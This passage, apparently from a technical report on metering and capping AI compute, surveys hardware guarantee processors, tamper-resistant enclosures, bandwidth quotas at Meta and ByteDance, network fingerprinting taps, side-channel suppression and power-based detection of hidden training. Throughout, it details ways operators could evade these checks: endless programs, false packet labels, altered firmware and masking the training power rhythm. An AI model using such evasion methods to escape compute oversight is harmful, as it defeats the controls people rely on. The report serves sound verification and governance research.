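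| Eight accelerators training, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

The delay comes from encrypting what enters and leaves the chip, and the arithmetic hardly slows down. Each time the host submits a program to the accelerator, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the serving software made about 185 submissions for each step of output, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without encryption. Bundling the submissions removes most of that delay. Encrypting traffic between accelerators also cut NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%, and software can't recover that loss.

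The main serving result for eight accelerators comes from five repeats in each mode in two separate sessions, which gave overheads of 2.8% and 3.6%. Many other figures come from single runs, with noise of about 2 percentage points. The abstract reports the low serving overheads and the 30% to 40% overhead for unmodified software but omits training, which has the highest overhead among the tuned workloads. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but the paired design makes their results fairly easy for others to check.

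If training took 11% to 13% longer across a cluster of 4,000 accelerators, the cluster would lose roughly 290,000 to 340,000 accelerator-hours of output a month. The loss could be greater, because the tests used only one server. In confidential mode, a network card can't write directly to the accelerator's memory, so data from other servers has to pass through the host's memory. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of that path or of attestation, and they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

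### A separate processor that can halt the accelerator

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, adds a second processor that checks the accelerator's work and can stop it. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad. In his talk *flexHEG* for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, he sets out conditions for such a device. Its owner must be able to trust that it will not be used for covert surveillance. The authority behind the rules must be able to block a computation whatever the owner tries, and a physical attack should leave the chip useless.

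In the more detailed version by Petrie and Aarne, a guarantee processor collects measurements from the accelerator, checks them against rules and signs the results. A secure enclosure protects both chips from physical tampering. The strongest design puts a component called an interlock on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, where it could monitor or block everything that enters or leaves. The design doesn't require trust in the accelerator's internal workings.

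How fast an interlock must be depends on where it sits. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. An interlock in a network card would handle the least traffic but, like a DPU, would miss anything that travels only over NVLink.

The guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. If an operator falsified 1% of declared operations, 500 random checks would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one falsified operation. Recomputation tests only declared operations, so to catch undeclared work the processor has to see every program that reaches the chip.

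### Counting operations across many accelerators

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the total number of operations that contributed to a model. A simple running total can count the same operations twice, because accelerators pass results back and forth. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back labelled "3,000". If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, though the two accelerators performed only 3,000.

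Their solution keeps a separate count for every accelerator:

1. Each accelerator powers off long enough to clear its memory, then starts with a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Whenever it sends data, its interlock attaches the full list of counts.
3. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own list, and for the rest it keeps the higher of the two counts.

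In the example, A's list ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total. A list for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still hide an earlier computation by importing its results as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne suggest either having an auditor inspect such data or having the system accept only data that is at least a few months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten sequential runs, spread over more than two years, to reach 10²⁷.

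This method measures how much computation went into one model, which is the quantity the EU's rules use. A quota needs a simpler figure, the amount of computation each accelerator did in a month, whichever model it served. But Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get this local count from the performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or an estimate based on power. The performance counters are the easiest of these for an operator to tamper with, so the local count, the part that matters most for a quota, remains unsolved.

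### Retrofitting against new silicon

A guarantee processor could go into existing machines or future chips. Building it into the accelerator gives the best access to data and makes tampering harder, because the signals never leave the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip maker would need one to four years to add it to its leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If a maker started in October 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and the second half of 2034.

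| Option | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering software in a protected virtual machine | Available now for single servers | The operator can run other work without it |
| New firmware for processors already on the chip | Two to four years if integration goes smoothly | Only the maker can sign it, and outsiders can't easily audit it |
| A replacement network card or management module | Two to four years if integration goes smoothly | An attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily |
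| A guarantee processor in new silicon | 3.7 to 7.9 years from the maker's start | Does nothing for chips already in use |

The firmware option is fairly plausible because NVIDIA's accelerators reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, including one that manages communication with the host and has full access to the chip. Among replaceable parts, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, since it already sits on a data path and operators can buy it from other makers. A management module like the BMC would be easier to swap, but it sits off the data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

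The network-card option conflicts with confidential computing as it currently works, because the card would need to read the accelerator's memory directly to check declared work, and confidential mode blocks that access. Petrie and Aarne note the conflict and say that NVIDIA may have to change this restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

One proposal puts the cost of a serious outside effort at $10 million to $100 million. Its target was large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction, but that target now looks very unlikely to be met. The prototype mentioned in the proposal measures an accelerator's power draw in fine detail, which falls far short of counting operations and halting work.

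### How long work continues after the limit

No published test appears to have timed how quickly a metered accelerator stops, but its parts give a rough idea.

If the meter checks the balance once a second, a cluster of 4,000 accelerators can overrun by about one accelerator-hour in total before the meter detects that the balance has run out. The interlock then stops passing new programs to the chip, but the running program continues to its end. Ordinary work would still stop almost at once because its programs are short. Petrie and Aarne assume each accelerator runs roughly ten programs a second, so each program would take about a tenth of a second. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, 181 programs ran in about 2.5 milliseconds.

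An operator who expects the cut-off can write a program that never ends, and the test loops that Sheinberg and colleagues ran on an A100 show that this takes little effort. Once the program's data is in the accelerator's memory, an interlock at the edge can't stop the program and can only keep its results from leaving. If the interlock blocked all output, the extra hours would be useless to a thief, but a cryptocurrency miner that succeeds needs to send out only a few bytes.

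A switch can halt a program partway through only if it sits in the circuits that do the work. Petrie's off-switch design does this by spreading thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip. When a block's allowance reaches zero, the logic it controls stops working and the chip produces errors. In the version Ansari describes, 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would occupy around 0.5% of an H100. Training jobs would still need a warning before the switch halts them.

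Some designs slow the chip instead. Ansari cites a scheme in which an accelerator without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 4,000 unlicensed accelerators could still do the work of 40 licensed ones, or 29,200 accelerator-hours a month.

### Tampering with the enclosure

Metering inside the accelerator fails if an operator can open the server and cut the meter out. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces of such an intrusion, like a broken seal, that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and acts at once, for example by erasing the chip's secret keys so that the chip can no longer sign readings.

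Evidence of tampering is enough if the operator fears discovery. Seals won't deter an operator who intends to break the agreement openly, so only a device that disables itself would help. Petrie and Aarne list several ways for a chip to destroy itself, including charged capacitors that overload it and a layer of material that burns through it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

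An enclosure could also derive its secret key from its physical structure. A fine mesh of conductors in the wall has slightly different electrical properties in every unit, and the chip could measure these to recreate its key. Drilling through the wall would change the measurements and destroy the key. This works without a battery, but recreating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

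Cooling and repairs complicate the design. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall without giving an attacker a way in. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to build than one around each chip, but nobody could open it to replace a failed part. If 5% of accelerators needed repair each year, a sealed box of eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack of 72 would have a chance of almost 98%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which would add to the cost.

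The best existing enclosures protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that only four devices on sale had the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

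Ansari points out that editing a chip's circuits with specialised laboratory equipment is slow work that doesn't scale to thousands of chips. This matters for a quota because an operator who modified 40 accelerators in a cluster of 4,000 would gain at most 29,200 unmetered accelerator-hours a month, or 1% of the cluster's capacity. A firmware flaw that worked on every chip would leave all 2.9 million hours unmetered. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room in each off-switch block for defences against attackers who read secrets from power use or disturb the voltage.

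### The supply chain

An attacker may not need to touch the finished chip. If the guarantee processor is retrofitted, a seller could divert some accelerators before anyone fits it. This is harder with new silicon, because the processor and the accelerator are made in the same manufacturing step. But a hidden flaw in the design would then spread to every chip in the production run, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from states.

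Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1% of 10,000 chips had been altered, scanning 300 would find at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, provided the scans could detect the change. A flaw in every chip would be present in any sample, but it might be part of the published design, in which case the scans would match the design.

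Another option is to fit guarantee processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority's answer, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not approve forbidden work alone. Petrie and Aarne concede that extra processors may also give a saboteur more chances to disrupt the chip.

### What ships and what exists only as a design

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness. The table shows those that bear on a quota.

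| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, on-site inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no new basic research | Remote attestation on commercial hardware, limits on cluster size set outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | Tamper-resistant operation counters, FlexHEG, off-switches inside the chip |
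| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Joint control of training runs by several parties, networking limits inside the chip |

The mechanisms in the top row mostly depend on the operator's cooperation or on inspectors' access. Those that would hold against a hostile operator are mainly in the third row. A company that wants a quota today can therefore use the meter inside the accelerator to supplement other checks, but not to replace them.

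Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so the ratings can lag behind the products. Ansari wrote, for instance, that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support several accelerators at once. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid published measurements on eight accelerators. Their results fill only part of the gap, because large training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators across many servers.

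### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, about 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with support at the highest level. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power. The measured slowdown for training on Blackwell was 11% or more. The 3% is a share of arithmetic and the 11% is a delay, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap is some reason to doubt the low estimates.

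Proponents reply that much of the hardware would serve other purposes. Petrie and colleagues expect companies to pay for encryption and attestation anyway, to protect their models from theft, and think metering could build on both. Petrie and Aarne add that an interlock could check a random sample of the data instead of encrypting all of it. These replies are reasonable for the electronics but less so for sealed enclosures, which make ordinary repairs harder.

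A guarantee processor would also be a new target. Anyone who took it over could stop the accelerator or approve forbidden work, and one flaw might affect every chip of that type. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX enclaves. The usual reply is that a small processor with a published design is easier to check than a whole accelerator. Davidad argues that mathematical proof can remove all exploitable bugs from software, citing HACMS, a US defence research project of the 2010s. He is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks. Operators who own the building can mount those attacks, so formal proof helps most at the first three levels.

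The remaining worry is that whoever writes the rules could halt accelerators to punish rivals or suppress lawful research. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist an off switch under foreign control. The concern is smaller when a company limits its own cluster, though its staff may still object to a meter that records what they run.

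Petrie and colleagues answer that several major states could be required to approve every rule. They also propose a version that can only verify claims, not stop anything, which they think would give states no new coercive power. That seems too strong, because a government could demand a signed usage report as a condition of operating and penalise anyone who refused, even if the chip had no off switch.

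Davidad would require every rule to be public and would let rule-makers permanently give up the power to impose certain restrictions. Petrie and Aarne consider a similar safeguard, a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. A high minimum would weaken the quota, while a very low one would give the owner little protection. If researchers later found a security flaw in the code for that minimum, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

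## Limiting and recording network traffic

Most designs for metering inside accelerators have not been built, but large companies have run bandwidth quotas on their own networks for years. These quotas show how a central allocator and enforcement at the edge work together across around 100,000 servers, though they can't replace an accelerator meter because network traffic is a poor measure of compute.

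### The token bucket

Bandwidth limits commonly use a token bucket, a counter that gains tokens at a fixed rate up to a maximum. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads.) Each packet uses one token per byte. If too few tokens remain, the device drops the packet, delays it or marks it as over the limit.

Suppose a bucket gains 125 million tokens a second, which allows 1 Gbit/s, and holds at most 250 million. A host that has sent nothing for two seconds has a full bucket and can send at 10 Gbit/s for about 0.22 seconds before the bucket is empty, and then at 1 Gbit/s. In any one hour it can send at most 450.25 GB.

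A compute lease is similar to a token bucket, except that only the issuer can refill it. A token bucket refills automatically over time, so an operator could cheat by running its clock fast instead of slow.

### How Meta grants bandwidth

*Network Entitlement* (Ahuja, Dangui et al., 2022) describes the quota system on the backbone network between Meta's data centres. By then the system had run for over two years and covered roughly 100 Tbit/s of traffic. Meta built it after single services repeatedly crowded out others. In one incident, a bug made a video app download duplicate videos. Traffic rose to 50% above the forecast peak within three minutes, and one priority class lost up to 8% of its traffic.

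A contract states how much bandwidth a service may use, specifying the service, priority class, region, rate and period. It also sets an availability target, such as 99.98%. The network team is responsible if the network fails to carry traffic within the contract, and the service's team is responsible if the service exceeds it.

Granting a contract takes four steps:

1. The network team forecasts each service's traffic for the next three months from past use and from planned changes, such as a move to a new region.
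2. It turns the forecast into a more flexible allowance. In one example, the advertising service in region A expects to send 300 Gbit/s to region B, 100 to C, 250 to D and 250 to E. If Meta reserved exactly those amounts, or 900 Gbit/s, the service couldn't shift traffic between destinations. Letting it send all 900 to any of them would take 3,600 Gbit/s of capacity. Meta splits the destinations into two groups, with 400 Gbit/s for B and C and 500 for D and E, which takes 1,800.
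3. It simulates failures, such as cut cables, and approves requests in order of priority as long as the network would still meet the availability target.
4. It stores the approved contract in a central database, which a program on every host consults.

A compute quota issuer faces the same trade-off as in step 2 when it decides how many accelerators a team's hours can move between.

Meta often can't approve all the traffic a service requests. The service may still send the rest, but delivery isn't guaranteed. The contract is therefore closer to the guaranteed minimum in Kueue than to a cap.

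### Hosts mark the excess and switches drop it

In Meta's first version, a central controller collected traffic figures from every host and set how much each one had to slow its traffic. This worked for about 10,000 hosts, but the calculation became harder as the number of hosts grew, and the limits sometimes slowed services while the network had unused capacity.

The hosts now work out the limits themselves. Each one publishes its sending rate to a shared data store, reads back the total for its service and compares it with the contract. If a service contracted for 5 Tbit/s sends 6, the hosts mark one-sixth of the traffic as over the limit by changing a priority field in the packet headers. Switches put marked packets in their lowest-priority queue, so they drop those first when a link is congested and deliver them when it isn't.

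Simply comparing the total with the contract turned out to be unstable. Ahuja and colleagues simulated a service that wanted 10 Tbit/s on a contract for 5. When the switches dropped every marked packet, the next measurement showed only 5 Tbit/s, so the hosts stopped marking and traffic jumped back to 10. The average stayed above the contract. Meta's current method looks only at unmarked traffic and adjusts the previous setting:

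new unmarked share = previous unmarked share × contract rate ÷ measured unmarked rate

If all 10 Tbit/s of traffic starts unmarked, the unmarked share falls to 50%. Unmarked traffic then measures 5 Tbit/s, which equals the contract, so the share stays there. In the simulation, this settled within about ten rounds, however much marked traffic the switches dropped. A compute quota that reacts to recent use could swing up and down if it treated a team whose jobs it had just stopped as a team with nothing to run.

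Meta marks all the traffic from some hosts rather than a portion of every host's traffic, because applications can usually work around a failed host but cope badly with scattered failed connections.

In September 2021 Meta tested the system on live traffic. It cut the bandwidth contract of Coldstorage, a photo storage service running on around 10,000 hosts, to 1 Tbit/s in one region. Switches then dropped 12.5%, 50% and finally 100% of the traffic over the limit, which the system marks. Traffic within the limit lost almost nothing at any stage. Reads stayed about as fast until switches dropped half the marked traffic, but writes slowed even at small losses. Only the 100% stage resembles a hard quota, since in normal operation marked traffic gets through whenever the network has room.

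### ByteDance moves enforcement into switches

*Net-P4ct* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, stopped using software on its hosts to slow traffic. A third of the peak incoming backbone traffic in one region came from cloud providers or the internet and never passed through a host running the software. The hosts also ran more than 50 versions of the Linux kernel, and the software would take about 20,000 processor cores across a million hosts.

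Slowing traffic on the host also caused outages. In one incident, the software limited a service to 100 Mbit/s. If the service had been sending 1 Gbit/s, surplus packets would have accumulated at 75,000 a second and filled the queue, which had room for about 10,000, in 0.13 seconds. The service shared that queue with everything else on the host, and some network cards stopped responding. A mistake in a quota program on the host can likewise stop work that is within the limit.

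Net-P4ct puts programmable switches at each entrance to the backbone. Hosts still tag their packets with a job number, but the switches do the measuring, in effect with two token buckets per job:

- Traffic within the job's guaranteed rate gets high priority.
- Traffic above that, but within the job's fair share of spare capacity, gets medium priority.
- Everything else gets low priority.

A central controller calculates the fair shares. It raises every job's share in proportion to its weight until some link is full, fixes the shares of the jobs on that link, and continues with the rest. In an example with three jobs, the third can use only 1 Gbit/s because its own link has no more capacity. The second shares a 10 Gbit/s link with the third and gets the other 9. The first shares a 15 Gbit/s link with the second and gets the remaining 6.

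ByteDance tried two ways of marking packets. The simpler one marks each packet separately, so packets from one connection can travel in different queues and arrive out of order. The other sorts a job's connections into 32 groups and marks a whole group at a time, based on its recent traffic. On a test network with three jobs, a total demand of 11 Gbit/s and a ceiling of 10 Gbit/s, both methods gave every job at least its guaranteed rate. A 50 GB transfer took 165 seconds with packet marking and 141 seconds with group marking. Marking packets used under 3% of a host's processor at 16,000 connections, compared with nearly 15% for slowing traffic on the host.

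ByteDance has deployed the system in four data centres and at 24 other network sites, for more than 500 jobs. Some services used to send over five times the bandwidth they had requested, but now even the heaviest users peak at no more than 150% of their request. Chen and colleagues credit both the switches and monthly reviews of the requests, so it is unclear how much the switches achieved alone. A peak of 150% would also be a poor result for a hard quota.

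If the switches lose contact with the controller, they keep their last settings. If a whole group of them fails, traffic goes around them. This suits a company that mainly wants to stay online, but it means the limit fails open, which gives a dishonest operator a reason to cause the failure. The design would also be hard to copy because Intel announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the switch chips. ByteDance is looking at moving the system to other chips.

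### When a host sends false labels

Neither system has to withstand a hostile host administrator (level 2). At Meta, each host measures its own traffic, reports the rate and marks the excess. An administrator could remove the program that does this and send everything unmarked. A single host could also falsely report an extremely high rate, which would make the honest hosts of the same service mark nearly all their traffic as excess.

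Net-P4ct is harder to cheat because the switch does the counting. But for internal traffic it relies on a job number that the host writes, and if that number is false, the switch counts the traffic toward another job. For outside traffic it matches the addresses and protocol, which involves no host software.

A switch can still enforce any limit that doesn't depend on the label. The table is an inference from how switches work and does not come from either company.

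| Limit | What the switch goes by | What a host gains from a false label |
|---|---|---|
| Per service | The job number in the packet | It can use other services' allowances |
| Per address | Source and destination addresses | Nothing, if the switch rejects source addresses that don't belong to the port |
| Per port | The cable the packet arrived on | Nothing |
| Whole cluster | All bytes crossing the boundary | Nothing |

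Suppose ten services each have a quota of 100 Gbit/s across the cluster's boundary. A host running one of them could label its packets as traffic from the other nine and use all 1,000 Gbit/s, up to the speed of its network card. If its switch port is capped at 10 Gbit/s, the host can't exceed that rate however it labels its packets. The cap works only if somebody other than the host's administrator runs the switch, and it can't divide bandwidth fairly among services on the same host.

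Routers could also check whether a label is plausible, as *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) proposes for traffic labelled as coming from AI agents. The router measures how long a flow lasts, how fast it is, how much data goes each way and how regularly packets arrive. A gateway that can follow the agent's session adds the number of tool calls in the chain. Without that record, the router uses the other four measures. In the experiments, the router judged each flow only once, after its first packets, so a host could probably keep a favourable label by sending traffic that fits it only at the start.

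*Trusted End Host Monitors for Securing Cloud Datacenters* (Shieh, Kandula and Greenberg, 2009) proposes moving enforcement from the network's chokepoints to monitors on each host. So much traffic converges at the chokepoints that filtering it there takes expensive custom hardware, whereas each host handles only its own traffic. The paper addresses cloud data centres, where customers are the untrusted party and the provider controls the hosts. If the provider is under a quota, the monitor has to run on something the provider doesn't control, and a separately managed DPU comes closest.

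### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves a cluster, but not which data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers an outsider checking an organisation that may be cheating (level 5). It proposes a traffic record that the operator can't rewrite afterwards and the outsider can't read.

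1. A gateway device sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each packet header that a sender could use to hide a message. The replacement values are random, and both parties contribute to them, so neither can choose them.
2. The device releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. A passive optical splitter on that cable lets the operator confirm that nothing else goes out.
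4. The operator keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks a fingerprint, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that can check it without showing it to the verifier.

The operator can't substitute other data at step 4, because it would have a different fingerprint. The verifier can't reconstruct the data from its fingerprint, but it could guess short texts and check which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could find any plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens.

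The estimated worst case for 100,000 accelerators serving 200 million tokens a second is 40 GB of outgoing data a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Disks to store a year of this traffic would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cluster's price. Storing one fingerprint per token would add 200 petabytes on the verifier's side, and storing one per 100 packets would reduce that to two petabytes.

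Nobody has built the device yet. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 8,000 times too slow for that worst case. Others have built the main parts separately, including devices that clean packet headers at 100 Gbit/s, and the team expects a demonstration to take a small group a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests keeping the taps simple enough for people to inspect physically. The taps would only collect evidence, and a separate cluster would run the complicated checks.

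The scheme aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the monitored cables. It does not stop the work itself, so a hidden job could run for months without changing the fingerprints. It also doesn't check whether declared work was allowed or limit hidden messages coming in. A cryptocurrency miner could again escape, because it sends out so little. Cankaya and colleagues say other checks on compute use have to cover this.

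Some data could still leave inside the model's answers. The team estimates that even if the verifier re-ran answers to check them, a fully busy cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak around 40 Mbit/s, enough for a terabyte of model weights in under three days. The estimate assumes that the operator controls every answer. Making model output exactly repeatable would reduce the leak, and the team calls this the most important remaining problem.

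### Closing off other routes

These measures assume that data can leave only through the monitored cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, considers what it would take to make that nearly true. The design it describes came out of three weeks of research.

The design aims only to limit any hidden route to a few kilobits a second, not to eliminate it. At 5 kbit/s, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each would take over three years. The design also assumes an adversary who agrees to monitoring and can't risk being caught even once, so every extra layer of detection helps the defender.

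The physical argument rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry:

capacity = frequency bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

The verifier can weaken the signal with barriers and raise the noise with jammers. To hold a channel 1 GHz wide to 1 kbit/s, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, but they don't have to let through the air, power and cooling that AI racks need. MIRI therefore combines several cheaper defences:

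- a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with metal sheets between the racks
- jammers inside the enclosure, and sensors that listen for signals that shouldn't be there
- filters on the power cables
- air gaps and vibration-damping mounts between racks, and a break in the cooling water's path
- equipment under the verifier's control that receives and resends every optical signal at the boundary
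- guards, cameras and unannounced inspections, with some hardware taken apart

MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. This excludes guards and inspections, which could cost much more. Taking apart ten $4 million racks could destroy $40 million of hardware. If the operator had altered a tenth of all racks, a random sample of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one altered rack.

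Nobody has built the whole design or tried to attack it, and MIRI says a prototype should come first. The bandwidth target is also less effective at enforcing a quota than at protecting weights. At 4 bytes a token, 5 kbit/s carries about 156 tokens a second, so a hidden model could still send out about 13 million tokens a day.

### How traffic limits restrict joint training

Caps on traffic between servers can make hidden compute less useful even when they can't prevent it. In the simplest form of joint training, every server holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the servers exchange and average their proposed changes to the model. With the usual method, each server sends nearly twice as much data as its own set of changes contains.

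The figures below are rough estimates for the European Commission's example model, which has 3.8 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, each host sends about 15 GB per exchange. The estimates assume that each step takes 10 seconds of computing and that computing pauses during each exchange.

| Cap per host | Time for one exchange | Output of 100 hosts that exchange after every step | Output of 100 hosts that exchange every 100 steps |
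|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 0.3 seconds | 97 hosts' worth | 100 hosts' worth |
| 10 Gbit/s | 12 seconds | 45 | 99 |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 7.6 | 89 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 20 minutes | 0.8 | 45 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 34 hours | under 0.01 | 0.8 |

With a cap of 100 Mbit/s, 100 hosts that exchange after every step get less done than a single host working alone. If they exchange a hundred times less often, the cap has to be a hundred times lower to have the same effect. According to MIRI, exchanging less often moderately reduces the model's quality for a given amount of computation. The table does not include this loss.

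A very low cap also hurts honest users. At 1 Mbit/s, saving one copy of this model to a storage server would take about 17 hours. Caps interfere less with machines that only answer customers' requests. According to MIRI, a group of eight racks of such machines needs only a few Gbit/s, apart from occasional file transfers. But ten such groups, each capped at 5 Gbit/s, could still train the example model together at 98% of full speed if they synchronized every 100 steps. With a model of 100 billion parameters, they would reach about 61% of full speed.

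The cap also doesn't limit traffic inside the boundary it surrounds. At the speed assumed earlier for the nine-month run on one server, a rack of 72 accelerators would train the example model in a month, and eight such racks would train it in under four days. Preventing the four-day run would mean capping traffic between the racks in a group, and legitimate training jobs need that bandwidth most.

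## Checking use with independent measurements

Traffic limits do not measure the work done inside a cluster, and an intruder with enough access can defeat any single meter on the host or the accelerator. A second check helps only if it does not fail along with the meter it checks.

### Sharing nothing with the edge meter

Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of defeating the edge meter, and the backstop misses 10% of the intrusions that get past it. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of intrusions escape both. If one password opens both systems and the intruder has a 2% chance of stealing it, that share rises to about 2.5%, and better sensors cannot bring it below 2%.

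Like a shared password, a shared component can let an attacker falsify two measurements at once. For example, a host's administrator can alter both a quota program on the host and a monitoring tool that reads utilization through the host's driver. Power readings from the BMC are better because they bypass the host's operating system. But if the BMC only relays readings from the accelerator's own power sensor, altered accelerator firmware could falsify both those readings and a meter inside the chip. A meter clamped around a power cable depends on neither the host's operating system nor the accelerator's firmware.

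Power meter credentials are easy to overlook because the meters usually belong to someone else. If a rack meter accepts the cluster's ordinary administrator accounts, a thief with one of those accounts can change the meter's calibration or delete its log. Separate passwords for the cluster and the meters don't help if one person or AI agent holds both, so an agent that repairs hosts should have no rights over the meters that check them.

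Two checks can fail together if they rely on the same information. If the edge meter and the backstop both use the same inventory, both will miss any accelerator that isn't listed. A meter on the building's power supply doesn't depend on the inventory, so its reading would still include that accelerator's power use.

The safest arrangement is for the quota issuer to own the sensor, hold its login credentials and receive its readings directly. The issuer then needs its own staff and equipment next to the building's electrical system, which is a real expense for a company that only wants to police itself.

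### The rhythm of training in a building's power

Training a large model on many accelerators proceeds in steps. The chips compute together, then exchange results, and their power draw drops by about 30% during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. Inference, in which a finished model answers requests, has no such synchronized cycle because the serving software keeps regrouping the requests.

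In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single power meter could pick out this beat. They simulated all the data-centre power because they had no measurements from a real facility. Their training simulation follows a published model, but they wrote the inference simulation themselves and did not check it against measured power.

The beat drifts, since one overheated chip or congested link slows every step, and a test for a fixed frequency soon loses it. The detector therefore follows the beat as it moves, with a method that researchers also use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves:

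1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical strength in that piece.
3. It finds the path through the pieces, one frequency per piece, with the highest total strength, after subtracting a penalty for each jump in frequency.
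4. It reports training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated recordings of permitted work exceed.

When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector found all of those whose beat drifted slightly or moderately and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs with a perfectly steady beat but only 23% of runs with moderate drift.

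The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second smooths out the beat, and detection was only 32% even with fast sampling. If the meter filters out fast changes before sampling, it needs about 3.4 readings a second. Such a meter is simple, but the electricity supplier's billing records are too coarse because they usually average over many minutes.

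A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that checks every five-minute window would raise about three alarms a day on a cluster with no hidden training, because a day contains 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up evidence over time. They compare each window with 5,000 training-free ones and calculate *p*, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They then multiply together the values of 1/(2√*p*) from successive windows and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

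An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 contributes only 0.7, so the total falls. A window with *p* = 0.01 contributes 5, so five in a row trigger the alarm after 25 minutes. Two windows that exceed all 5,000 would trigger it in ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, this rule gave three false alarms.

Operators who tried to hide their compute use mostly failed. In 43 of 46 combinations of strategy and intensity, the detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. The strongest strategy the team found hid 73% of windows. By accumulating evidence over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of 200 simulated runs that used this strategy, 44% of them within the first hour. Most of the other 13% would probably have escaped however long the monitoring continued.

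Hiding this way required 93% more compute to reach the same training result, or 81% more after the team tuned the training settings. The team measured this on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the figure for a large model could differ. If the 93% figure held, a thief who needed 100,000 accelerator-hours would have to take 193,000, leaving nearly twice as much stolen compute for every other check to detect.

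The detector responds to any steady rhythm, including those that bulk inference jobs and the accelerators' own power controls can produce. Equipment that smooths a building's load to protect the electricity grid could remove the rhythm, in which case the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the accelerators. The method does not cover training that runs without synchronized steps.

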